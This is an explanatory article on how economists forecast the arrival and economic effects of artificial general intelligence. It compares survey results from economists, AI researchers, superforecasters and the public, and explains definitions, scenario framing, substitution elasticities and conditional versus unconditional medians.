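# Economists' views on the likelihood and timing of artificial general intelligence

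## What economists mean by AGI and how they forecast it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the work humans do, or at least the non-physical work. Economists care about AGI because labour is the largest input to a modern economy. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers. A machine that could replace workers generally might change how fast the economy grows and who receives the income. AI researchers, company leaders, professional forecasters and users of prediction markets all publish timelines, or forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Economists more often forecast how AI will affect output, jobs and wages.

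Economists' forecasts can seem contradictory because they pair substantial advances in AI with ordinary economic growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026 how far AI would advance by 2030. On average, the economists gave a 61.4 percent probability to "moderate" or "rapid" progress. Even the moderate scenario describes AI that can do almost all five-day freelance programming jobs, and taxis that can drive themselves anywhere a person can. Yet the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, barely above the 2.4 percent of 2021–2025. Macroeconomists who answered a different poll in late 2026 also expected ordinary growth to continue, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). They saw a collapse in AI spending as the likely cause of the next recession,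 an answer that treats AI as an investment boom rather than a new kind of worker.

Separating the two judgements in a growth forecast resolves the contradiction. An economist has to decide when AI will be able to do a given range of work, and then how quickly firms will use it and how much output will rise as a result. The surveyed economists expected AI to gain these capabilities fairly soon but to affect the economy slowly. In their written reasons, they most often cited uneven and delayed adoption, comparing AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and limits on energy, chips and data centres.

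### How the definition moves the date

Karger and colleagues define AGI as AI that performs tasks, and bundles of tasks, better than the vast majority of current workers, especially in white-collar jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in current use. The table gives the ones that matter most for economics. The dates in it come from that review and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a standing panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters.

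| Kind of definition | What has to be true | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| By tasks | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 (AI researchers, 2023) |
| By occupations | Machines fully automate human labour | 2116 (same survey) |
| By jobs and cost | An AI product outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if it happens before 2100 (expert panel, spring 2026) |
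| By economic effect ("transformative AI") | AI changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | Depends on a growth forecast as well as a capability forecast |

A single survey of 2,778 AI researchers produced both dates, 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines that can do every job. The gap is hard to justify, because machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job too. Sarma and colleagues classify it as a framing effect, in which a change of wording changes the answer. Either date is of little use without the question the researchers were asked. Easier definitions of AGI can also lead to earlier forecasts. In early 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected AGI in about 2033, but the site's questions need criteria that can be checked, and those criteria set a lower bar than many definitions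 of AGI.

An economist's definition of AGI should include cost, because a system that does an accountant's work at fifty times the salary would not replace accountants. The panel's definition allows AI to cost up to five times as much as human labour. At that price, most employers would keep the human unless speed was worth paying for, so AGI could exist by this definition and have little effect on employment. Karger and colleagues set a stricter standard in their scenarios, telling respondents to count a capability as achieved only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people.

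Other definitions also require AI to have a particular economic effect. Researchers often take "transformative" to mean a tenfold acceleration of growth. Some forecasters instead require a year in which world output is at least 15 percent above its previous peak. An economist might expect machines to match people at every task by 2035 but expect growth never to pass 5 percent. That economist would answer "2035" when asked about AGI defined by tasks, but "never" when asked about transformative AI defined by the 15 percent cut-off.

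Economists use the term "transformative AI" a great deal, often for an assumption rather than a prediction. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, sets out nine "grand challenges" for the field, including growth, innovation and income distribution. In September 2025 the three economists held a conference and asked speakers to assume that the technology exists and work out the consequences for their own subjects. As they recount in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, they described it as millions of systems at least as good as the brightest people in virtually every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster. Speakers did not have to say whether or when such systems would arrive, so a paper from the conference is poor evidence of its author's timeline.

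As of December 2026, AI systems carry out long software tasks on their own, solve research problems in mathematics and speed up a good deal of office work. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), an October survey from the AI company Anthropic, reports that 26 percent of US adults who use AI at work say a task suited to AI now takes a quarter of the time or less. Among Anthropic's own staff, the figure is 59 percent. In May, on a test run by the evaluation group METR, an Anthropic model succeeded 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert about three hours.

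### From a capability to its effect

A short timeline and a low growth forecast can go together. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, write that the explosion in capabilities predicted by technologists is already happening, and link to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, a result in the mathematics of fluid flow. Yet they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. That would be about twice the recent American rate, and is low only compared with the forecasts of AI insiders such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has spoken of 10 to 15 percent. A person could just as coherently expect AGI in 2070 and explosive growth once it comes.

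Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capable system first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes productivity or employment. Computer scientists usually forecast the first date and economists the last, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

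Economists call the spread of a technology from first availability to general use its diffusion. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. AI may spread faster, since companies can deliver software instantly over the internet, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But opening an account is much easier than reorganising a firm, so rapid user growth is weak evidence that productivity will rise as quickly. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) distinguishes the share of labour tasks that AGI could in principle perform at a given level of capability from the share that firms actually hand over after accounting for cost, profit and the difficulty of changing. AGI timelines concern the first share, while economic growth depends on the second.

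### Output, tasks and bottlenecks

Economists usually measure an economy's output by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. Growth forecasts normally refer to real GDP, which is adjusted for inflation. GDP can grow because more people work, because firms install more machines, or because the same people and machines produce more. Economists track the last of these with total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Many estimates of AI's effect are estimates of TFP, and they depend heavily on the economist's assumptions. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two influential 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, which use the same formula but reach very different conclusions because their inputs differ.

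With AGI, output could rise while the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, falls. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models one such case. In its "extreme" scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth rises to 15 percent a year, and the labour share drops from 60 to 45 percent. In its "modest" scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Both scenarios come from one model under different assumptions about AI, and the paper does not claim that either is likely.

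Economists usually get from AI's abilities to such numbers by dividing work into tasks. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) traces this approach to research by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane in 2003, which moved the study of automation from whole occupations to the tasks within them. A lawyer's job, for example, includes searching documents, drafting, advising clients and appearing in court. Software may take over the searching without replacing the lawyer in court. Automation can also create new tasks for people, as Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo stress in later work, so the number of tasks machines can do is not enough by itself to determine how many jobs will be lost.

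How much output rises when machines take over some tasks depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task or input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that firms use when the relative price of those inputs changes by one percent. The effect on output differs depending on whether the elasticity is above or below one. For example, a firm might make building surveys from desk analysis, which AI can do, and site visits, which only people can do, with equal weight on each. Suppose AI makes analysis 100 times more plentiful and the number of visits stays the same.

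- With an elasticity of one, output is the geometric mean of the two inputs: √(100 × 1) = 10. The firm produces ten times as much as before.
- With an elasticity of one half, output is their harmonic mean: 2 ÷ (1/100 + 1/1) ≈ 1.98. The firm does not quite double its output, and no further amount of analysis will take it past double.

In the low-elasticity case, the site visit is a bottleneck, a task that machines have not taken over and that limits output however cheap everything else becomes. Agrawal and colleagues summarise an argument by the economist Ben Jones that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would be bottlenecks to innovation even if AI supplied unlimited intelligence. An economist who believes that many such bottlenecks will remain can accept a very early date for AGI in non-physical work and still forecast modest growth.

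### Medians, percentiles and conditions

Researchers usually summarise a group's forecasts by the median, the answer with half the group above it and half below. Individual forecasters can also use percentiles to express their uncertainty. If a forecaster's 10th percentile for growth is 1 percent and their 90th is 6 percent, they think there is a one in ten chance of growth below 1 percent and a one in ten chance of growth above 6 percent. For dates, the spread is often more informative than the median. For example, the expert panel's median year for AGI is 2050, but the panel also gave a 25 percent probability of AGI by 2039.

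That forecast is also conditional, meaning that it applies only if a certain assumption holds. Here the assumption is that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought was 80 percent likely. An unconditional forecast averages over all the possibilities, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is. Suppose an economist expects growth of 2 percent if AI progress is slow, 2.5 percent if it is moderate and 3.5 percent if it is rapid, with probabilities of 40, 45 and 15 percent. The unconditional forecast is 0.40 × 2 + 0.45 × 2.5 + 0.15 × 3.5, or about 2.5 percent.

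Economists forecast modest growth even if AI progresses rapidly, so their low average forecast doesn't seem to be hiding a scenario with dramatic growth. When Karger and colleagues asked economists to assume that AI would surpass humans in most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median growth forecast for the late 2040s rose only to 3.5 percent. This suggests that doubts about AI's effects, and not just about its arrival, keep the forecasts down.

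### What growth rates mean over time

Small differences in annual growth lead to large differences in income over decades, because growth compounds. At a constant annual rate *g*, income doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years, which for low rates is about 70 divided by the percentage rate.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Income after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 |
| 2.5% | 28 | 1.4 |
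| 3.5% | 20 | 1.7 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2.0 |
| 15% | 5 | 8.1 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |

Raising annual growth from 2.5 to 3.5 percent shortens the time income takes to double by eight years, though the difference looks small in a survey result. Growth of 30 percent, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, would multiply income about fiftyfold in 15 years, while growth of 4.7 percent would double it. For this reason, Moll and Imas advise forecasters to ask first how much richer people will be in 15 years and then work out the annual rate. They suspect that most people would forecast lower growth this way. If growth stays near 2 percent for the first few years, it must later exceed 4.7 percent for income to double on time. Moll and Imas have also bet money that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

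## What surveys of economists say about AI progress to 2030

The best-documented evidence of how far economists expect AI to advance comes from a survey in which Karger and colleagues described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030 and asked economists how likely each was. On average, the economists gave 38.6 percent to slow progress, 47.4 percent to moderate progress and 14.0 percent to rapid progress. Only the rapid scenario resembles AGI, so economists seem to regard AGI by 2030 as a real possibility but not the likely outcome. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the sample was small and the question was unusual.

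### Who answered

Karger and colleagues hoped to recruit about 150 economists: 50 who study AI, 50 who study growth and technological change, and 50 who are well known. They found the first two groups mainly through citation counts and the staff lists of leading economics departments. Members of these groups needed a doctorate in economics or a related field, a job as an economist, and either 300 citations or a post at a top-100 institution. For the third group, they invited every winner of the Nobel Prize in economics, highly ranked authors at American institutions, and the members of a prominent polling panel.

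The researchers surveyed economists alongside AI company staff and AI policy researchers, inviting 4,866 experts in all. Only 147 finished, 90 of them economists. The researchers kept the 69 economists who met the entry criteria, of whom 24 work on AI, 43 work on growth and technology, and 2 are well known. At most about 2,800 invitations went to company staff and policy researchers, so more than 2,000 must have gone to economists, fewer than one in twenty of whom completed the survey.

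The length of the questionnaire probably explains much of this. It took eight hours on average, because it also covered growth, jobs, inequality and six policy proposals. Experts received $100 an hour for between five and ten hours, and could win one of ten $500 prizes for the best written reasoning, rather than for accurate forecasts. Senior economists have little reason to give up a working day for $800, and the final sample was more junior than the list of people invited.

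| | Economists who took part | Economists invited |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 years of experience | 26% | 57% |
| Based in Europe | 60% | 41% |
| Based in North America | 35% | 55% |
| No publication in a top-five journal | 63% | 44% |
| Fewer than 1,000 citations | 42% | 25% |

To correct for this, Karger and colleagues used years of experience and continent to give more weight to the kinds of economist who were scarce in the sample. The most heavily weighted economist counted about thirteen times as much as the least. The weights made little difference to the scenario answers. The median probability of slow progress is 38.3 percent with them and apparently 39.9 percent without them. But weights can only correct for traits that the researchers measured. Economists willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, and the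 weights cannot show whether that interest makes them expect faster progress.

The researchers also checked each person's answers for contradictions. Scenario probabilities had to add up to 100 percent, and an overall forecast of growth, for example, had to lie between that person's highest and lowest forecasts for the separate scenarios. Anyone who failed a check could revise the answer or stand by it. This step removed some economic forecasts but none of the 69 economists' scenario probabilities.

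### The three scenarios

Each scenario is about a page long and covers research, problem-solving, creative work, the ability to act independently, and robotics. The examples below come from the full descriptions.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student, but rarely solves hard problems in new ways | Runs laboratories with human assistants and quickly improves solar cells or fusion components | Finishes years of research in days, weeks or months, and invents cancer cures for individual patients |
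| Software | Does about half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Does almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | Outperforms every human freelancer |
| Office work | Resolves most customer complaints alongside a human team | Can replace nearly a whole customer service team and run projects lasting several days | Surpasses paralegals and bookkeepers, and runs a publishing company as well as a highly competent chief executive |
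| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept with ordinary editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Driving | No car can drive itself everywhere | Taxis drive themselves anywhere a person can | Driverless taxis are 99.9 percent safer than human drivers and also go off-road |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any American home as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and repair the plumbing |

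The rule that AI must be as cheap and reliable as people capped its computing cost at a 2025 professional's pay for the same amount of time. Taken literally, this penalizes fast systems, because an AI that did a day's work in ten minutes could cost no more than ten minutes of a person's pay. Most respondents probably read the rule more loosely, to mean that AI should do the job for no more than a person would charge. Even on that reading, the rule excludes impressive demonstrations that are too expensive or unreliable for ordinary use.

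Respondents also had to consider what AI could do, regardless of whether anyone was using it. Laws, social norms or the effort of installing new systems might keep a capable AI out of most workplaces. The economists thought the gap between capability and use could be wide. In the rapid scenario, where no freelance programmer could keep up with AI, their median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 24.2 percent of American work hours in 2030, up from an estimated 3.35 percent in 2024.

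### How much the economists disagreed

The averages conceal a wide range of opinion, especially about slow progress.

| Scenario | Average | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 16.8% | 38.3% | 60.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 31.5% | 50.0% | 64.5% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 20.0% |

A quarter of the economists thought slow progress at least 60 percent likely, while another quarter put it below 17 percent. They disagreed less about rapid progress. Most thought it unlikely, though a quarter gave it at least a 20 percent chance. The average for rapid progress was 14 percent, higher than the median of 10 percent because a few economists gave high answers. The other groups in the survey gave broadly similar odds.

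A second sample of economists expected faster AI progress. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute gave a shortened version of the survey to its standing panel, and 54 economists answered. Their median probability for rapid progress was 20 percent, twice the figure in the main survey, and their median for slow progress was only 25 percent. The panel's economists may hold different views from those in the main survey. They also answered within three weeks in February and early March, whereas some economists in the main survey answered as early as October, before several months of further AI progress. Either way, "about one in seven" is a less certain estimate of economists' opinion than the decimal places suggest, and a range of 10 to 20 percent is safer.

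### How close the rapid scenario is to AGI

In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people in every office job the scenario mentions, which meets Karger and colleagues' definition of AGI. The scenario goes beyond that definition by including robots that can fix a sink in a stranger's house. It stops short of full automation because people still set the overall direction, while machines do the daily work. The moderate scenario falls clearly below AGI. AI replaces customer service teams and most freelance programmers, but people still run the companies and work alongside AI in the laboratories.

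The 14 percent is still not the economists' probability of AGI by 2030. It could be too low because AI might master office work while robots remained clumsy. Many definitions would count that as AGI, but judges might decide such a world was closer to the moderate scenario. It could also be too high because the rapid scenario only has to be the best match of the three, so a world that fell well short of its description would still count as rapid if it were even further from the moderate one. Which error is larger depends mostly on how far robots lag behind software.

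The scenario question also covers only one date. An economist who expects AGI in 2033 and another who expects it in 2090 could both give rapid progress a 5 percent chance, so their answers don't show when they expect AGI. Members of the standing panel, who include economists, are asked directly for the year they expect it.

### What the question asked

Forecasting AI's abilities is difficult partly because no official statistic will show who was right. Karger and colleagues therefore asked economists to imagine a panel of AI experts, economists and policy specialists choosing, at the end of 2030, the scenario that best matched the world at that time. The respondents then gave the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. This question has a definite answer, but each forecast combines a prediction of how good AI will be with a prediction of how experts will describe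 it.

The questionnaire may also have anchored respondents. It told them that experts on the standing panel, asked a similar question in June 2025, had on average expected 29.8 percent of panellists to choose slow progress, 47.9 percent moderate and 22.3 percent rapid. These figures are shares of a vote, but Karger and colleagues wanted the probability that each option would win it. An economist who was confident in those shares should have given moderate progress a probability close to 100 percent, since it would win easily. The economists gave it 47.4 percent on average, almost the same as the 47.9 percent share they had just read.

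That may be a coincidence, since economists who disagree strongly about the future could produce the same average without looking at the earlier figures. They also gave rapid progress a probability far below 22.3 percent, so they did not simply copy the numbers. But some may have treated the vote shares as probabilities, or started from them and adjusted.

The survey also offered no option below slow progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI does half of all one-day freelance programming jobs as cheaply and reliably as a person. An economist who expected AI to stall at its 2025 level would still have had to choose this scenario, so the 38.6 percent given to slow progress covers both steady progress and none. The labels may have mattered too, since "moderate" sounds like the sensible answer to someone without a firm opinion. For both reasons, the 61.4 percent that economists gave to moderate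 or rapid progress is weaker evidence of their optimism than it appears.

### The dispute over the expert panel

The same three scenarios had already caused a public argument. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its standing panel and reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress and a 28 percent chance of slow progress. A critic on an online forum objected that this summary left out the words "best matching", so readers would think experts gave a 23 percent chance to everything in the rapid description. The critic also objected that the institute had asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, and an expected vote share is not a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote may be 90 percent sure that the candidate will win.

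Connacher Murphy, who worked on both surveys, accepted the first objection and promised a correction. The institute then reworded the result to match the original question, and now reports that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. One of the panel's own forecasters admitted misreading the question in the way that appeared in the report, which suggests that other participants could have misread it too.

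The critic also complained that the slow scenario was much too advanced, calling it AGI or nearly AGI. A grant-maker who had recommended funding for the institute replied that most of the slow scenario looked close to what AI could already do in 2025. He pointed out that the instructions asked only for the best match, and that respondents had put most of their weight on the faster scenarios, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had found the slow one far-fetched. He agreed that the question could have included an option for progress slower than all three scenarios.

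The critic answered this well. Answers to one version of a question don't reveal how people would have answered another. If a low percentage for slow progress shows that the wording did no harm, a high one would too, because it would mean respondents saw past the wording. The institute could test the wording's effect by giving half of a sample a fourth, slower option. AI researchers give very different dates for automating all tasks and all occupations, which is a reason to take the possibility of such an effect seriously.

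A related difficulty appears in the written explanations of two panellists, who both favoured moderate progress but had very different amounts of progress in mind. One expected AI to handle software projects lasting weeks or months by 2030, and thought that this matched the moderate scenario. The other thought the moderate scenario was already achievable if firms made proper use of the latest systems, except perhaps for the robots.

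Karger and colleagues avoid the confusion over vote shares by asking directly for a probability. The qualification about best matches still applies but is easy to lose. In their own summary for general readers, they usually say that a scenario would "most closely match" the world of 2030, but they also mention a 14 percent chance of the rapid scenario "materializing".

### The Clark Center polls

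Karger and colleagues' sample includes almost no prominent economists, but such economists do answer shorter questions. The Clark Center for Global Markets at the University of Chicago regularly polls more than 80 of them, split between a US and a European panel, according to its *US Economic Experts Panel*. Members say whether they agree with a statement and how confident they are, and may add a comment.

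In its 2025 survey *AI and Growth*, the Clark Center asked its US and European panels whether adopting AI would cause "a substantial increase in the growth rates of real per capita income" in the United States and Western Europe within ten years. Weighted by confidence, the two panels' answers were nearly the same.

| Panel | Strongly agree | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 4% | 42% | 47% | 8% |
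| European | 2% | 42% | 50% | 6% |

Few panellists in the Clark Center's poll rejected the idea, and the largest group had no firm view. A second statement in the poll made the same prediction about unemployment. Daron Acemoglu of MIT commented that applications that could substantially raise productivity did not yet exist, and that complex organisations would need time to adopt them even if AI became much better. He distinguished progress in AI from its use, but the poll recorded only one vote covering both.

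An earlier US poll, probably from 2023, covered a period further ahead. The Clark Center asked whether using AI over the following ten years would substantially raise growth in the two decades after that, and whether AI's effect would be substantially bigger than the internet's had been over the previous two decades. Barry Eichengreen of Berkeley thought a window from 2033 to 2053 was about right, given how long earlier technologies had taken to spread. Eric Maskin of Harvard expected growth to increase very substantially in the end, though perhaps after more than ten years. Richard Thaler of Chicago asked why AI should make a difference if the internet and the smartphone together had not. Because this poll and the 2025 one cover different periods, a difference in the votes would not show that economists had changed their minds.

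Weighting by confidence also makes "uncertain" harder to interpret. In the earlier poll, Acemoglu answered "uncertain" with a confidence of 6 and Joseph Altonji of Yale answered "agree" with a confidence of 3, so Acemoglu's vote counted twice as much. Caroline Hoxby of Stanford commented, "I am confident that this is uncertain." An economist who is sure that nobody knows the answer can therefore add more to the "uncertain" total than one who tentatively agrees adds to the "agree" total.

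These polls provide very little information about economists' views on AGI. Their statements do not mention AGI or specify any level of AI capability, and the Clark Center defines "substantial" only as large enough to matter for the behaviour in question. Half a percentage point of extra growth a year might qualify, and ordinary office software could conceivably produce that. An economist who thinks AGI is impossible could therefore agree with the 2025 statement, while one who expects AGI in 2034 could disagree because firms would need more than a year or two to reorganise around it.

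## How economists' timelines compare with those of AI researchers and forecasters

Researchers can only tell whether economists expect AGI later than other people do by asking everyone the same question at about the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with its standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three surveys, which started in June 2025. At least one survey was completed by 339 experts: 68 economists, 76 computer scientists, 76 AI company staff and 119 policy researchers. LEAP also includes 60 superforecasters, who made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

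Panellists answer five or six questions roughly once a month. Experts can earn $2,000 a year for taking part, plus prizes for accuracy. The prizes give them a reason to think hard about forecasts for 2027, but probably do little to improve forecasts for 2050, because the institute has planned for only "at least three years" of surveys.

The economists on LEAP are fairly senior. Almost four in five are professors, and 44 percent work at institutions with a top-50 economics department. The institute drew them from the most cited authors on AI and technology, attendees of economics conferences on AI, and members of the Clark Center's US panel. Most probably follow AI more closely than a typical economist.

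### Differences between professions

Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between the four professions. They used 14 questions whose answers clearly indicate faster or slower AI progress, such as how well AI will do on a difficult mathematics test or what share of ride-hailing trips will be driverless. Many questions covered several years or asked for low, middle and high estimates, so the 14 questions produced 68 forecasts. With six possible pairs of professions, this gave 408 comparisons. The researchers ran a Mann–Whitney test for each one, which ranks all the answers and checks whether one group's tend to be higher than the other's.

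The professions differed significantly in 32 of the 408 comparisons, or 7.8 percent. At the 5 percent threshold Murphy and colleagues used, chance alone would produce about 20. The extra dozen are weak evidence of a real difference because the comparisons are not independent. An economist who expects fast progress will usually give high answers for both 2027 and 2030, so happening to recruit a few such economists can produce several significant differences. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the result calls into question the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI progress and company staff optimistic.

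They also warn that small groups make differences harder to detect. One way to measure the difference between company staff and economists is to compare every employee with every economist and take the percentage of pairs in which the employee's forecast is higher, minus the percentage in which it is lower. By a rough calculation, with 76 employees and 68 economists, this margin has to reach about 27 percentage points for the test to detect it four times out of five. For comparison, the margin between experts and the public on driverless rides was 26 points. The median expert expected 20 percent of trips to be driverless by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 12 percent. A large and consistent gap between economists and company staff would have shown up somewhere in the 14 questions, but the test could easily have missed a modest one.

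People within each profession disagree widely, so it is also hard to predict someone's forecasts from their profession. Across all the questions, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. For example, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81 percent chance of solving, or helping substantially to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 percent or less.

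None of these early questions were about when AGI would arrive, and several were about the use of AI rather than its abilities. The best comparison of views on AI's overall level of ability comes from the probabilities that different groups gave to scenarios in early 2026.

### The odds of rapid progress by 2030

In both LEAP and the survey by Karger and colleagues, several groups estimated how likely the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios were. The table shows each group's median probability for each scenario, without the weights Karger and colleagues used in their main results.

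| Group | Rapid, Karger and colleagues (Oct 2025–Feb 2026) | Rapid, LEAP (Feb–Mar 2026) | Slow, Karger and colleagues | Slow, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% | 39.9% | 25% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 15% | 23% | 30% | 20% |
| Computer scientists | Not surveyed | 15% | Not surveyed | 25% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% | 40.5% | 26% |
| General public | 19% | 20% | 30% | 28% |

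Economists thought rapid progress slightly less likely than company staff and policy researchers did, by 5 percentage points in one survey and 3 in the other. The two samples of economists differed by 10 points, so which economists were surveyed, and when, mattered more than whether respondents were economists or people who work on AI. In LEAP, the middle half of economists' answers ranged from 10 to 30 percent, and the middle half of answers from company staff and policy researchers ranged from 12 to 30 percent.

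The computer scientists on LEAP thought rapid progress less likely than the economists did. This is some evidence against the view that technical knowledge of AI leads to short timelines and that economists lack it. People who build AI or work on AI policy gave the highest odds by a small margin, and academic computer scientists gave some of the lowest.

Small differences in these odds deserve little weight, because a group can apparently give the rapid scenario higher odds while expecting less progress on most specific developments. In LEAP's first survey, the public expected 26 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario, while the experts expected 23 percent. Yet the public predicted significantly less progress than the experts in 71 percent of the 68 forecasts about specific developments.

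### When the panel expects AGI

In LEAP's eighth survey, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for a date. It defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, in all sectors, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks that they do.
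- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, if it happened at all. The median expert put the probability at 80 percent and the year at 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also put the probability at 80 percent, and the year at 2047.

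A footnote in the institute's summary also describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the best humans at the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, but the footnote sets no limit on cost. It is safer to apply the dates to the two-part definition, because it is much more detailed and the institute presents the dates alongside it.

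The institute can score the question because it asks when most of the panel will agree, but this makes the answer depend partly on the panel's judgement. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* works through a similar case. A forecaster gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance, and expects the panel to recognise it 90 percent of the time when it has happened and to see it mistakenly 20 percent of the time when it has not. The chance that the panel announces rapid progress is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36 percent, well above the forecaster's 23 percent for rapid progress itself. With AGI, the panel's judgement could also make the answer later than the date an expert expects for AGI itself. An expert who expects AGI in 2045, but thinks that most colleagues will need five years to accept it, should answer 2050.

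The summary gives no separate date for economists, and their median can't be worked out from the panel's. Murphy and colleagues gave each of the four professions equal weight in the early surveys. If the institute still does so, economists account for a quarter of the expert figure. Even if every economist on LEAP expected AGI after 2050, the panel's median would still be 2050 as long as two-thirds of the other experts expected it sooner. Economists have answered most other questions much as their fellow panellists did, so 2050 is a reasonable guess for their median.

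Superforecasters seem to have shifted toward expecting faster AI progress than the experts do. In the 2025 surveys, they predicted less progress than the experts in 26 percent of comparisons and more in only 4 percent. By spring 2026, their predicted date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. In February, however, they still gave lower odds of rapid progress than the experts did, so the change may be recent or may depend on the question.

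### Why the unconditional date is later

The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying each conditional probability by the 80 percent chance of that happening gives the unconditional probability.

| By the end of | Probability if AGI arrives before 2100 | Probability overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability of AGI by 2050 is 40 percent. It reaches 50 percent when the conditional probability reaches 0.50 ÷ 0.80, or 62.5 percent. That is halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065, so if probability rises evenly between those years, the unconditional median falls in about 2057. This is approximate because the expert with the median probability and the expert with the median date are probably different people.

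The correction grows quickly as people become more doubtful that AGI will arrive this century. Suppose economists gave the same conditional dates as everyone else but only a 60 percent chance of AGI this century. Their overall probability would reach 50 percent only when the conditional probability reached 83 percent, some time after 2065. If they gave a 45 percent chance, they would have no median date before 2100. Their conditional median would be 2050 in both cases, so a published conditional median for economists would be of limited use without their probability of AGI this century.

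### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, with several co-authors, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, so the results are now three years old. The researchers' combined answers implied a 50 percent chance that AI could do every task by 2047, and the same chance for every occupation by 2116. A very similar survey a year earlier had produced 2060 and 2164. Because the median date for every task moved by 13 years in one year, its exact value in either survey means little.

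The researchers' date of 2047 comes from combining individual forecasts, so it need not match any one researcher's answer. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves, and both steps involve judgement. Suppose three researchers think the chance of AGI by 2047 is 95, 35 and 20 percent. The average is 50 percent, so an analyst who averages the curves will report 2047 as the group's date. An analyst who takes the median at each date will report a later year, because the median for 2047 is only 35 percent. LEAP reports medians, so some of the difference between its dates and the researchers' could come from how the forecasts were combined.

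A newer survey, from December 2024, covered more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites its forecast for mathematics but gives no date for AGI. The median researcher expected AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054, but OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Researchers asked today would probably give earlier dates for AGI than they did in 2023, though success in mathematics might not change their views of other work as much.

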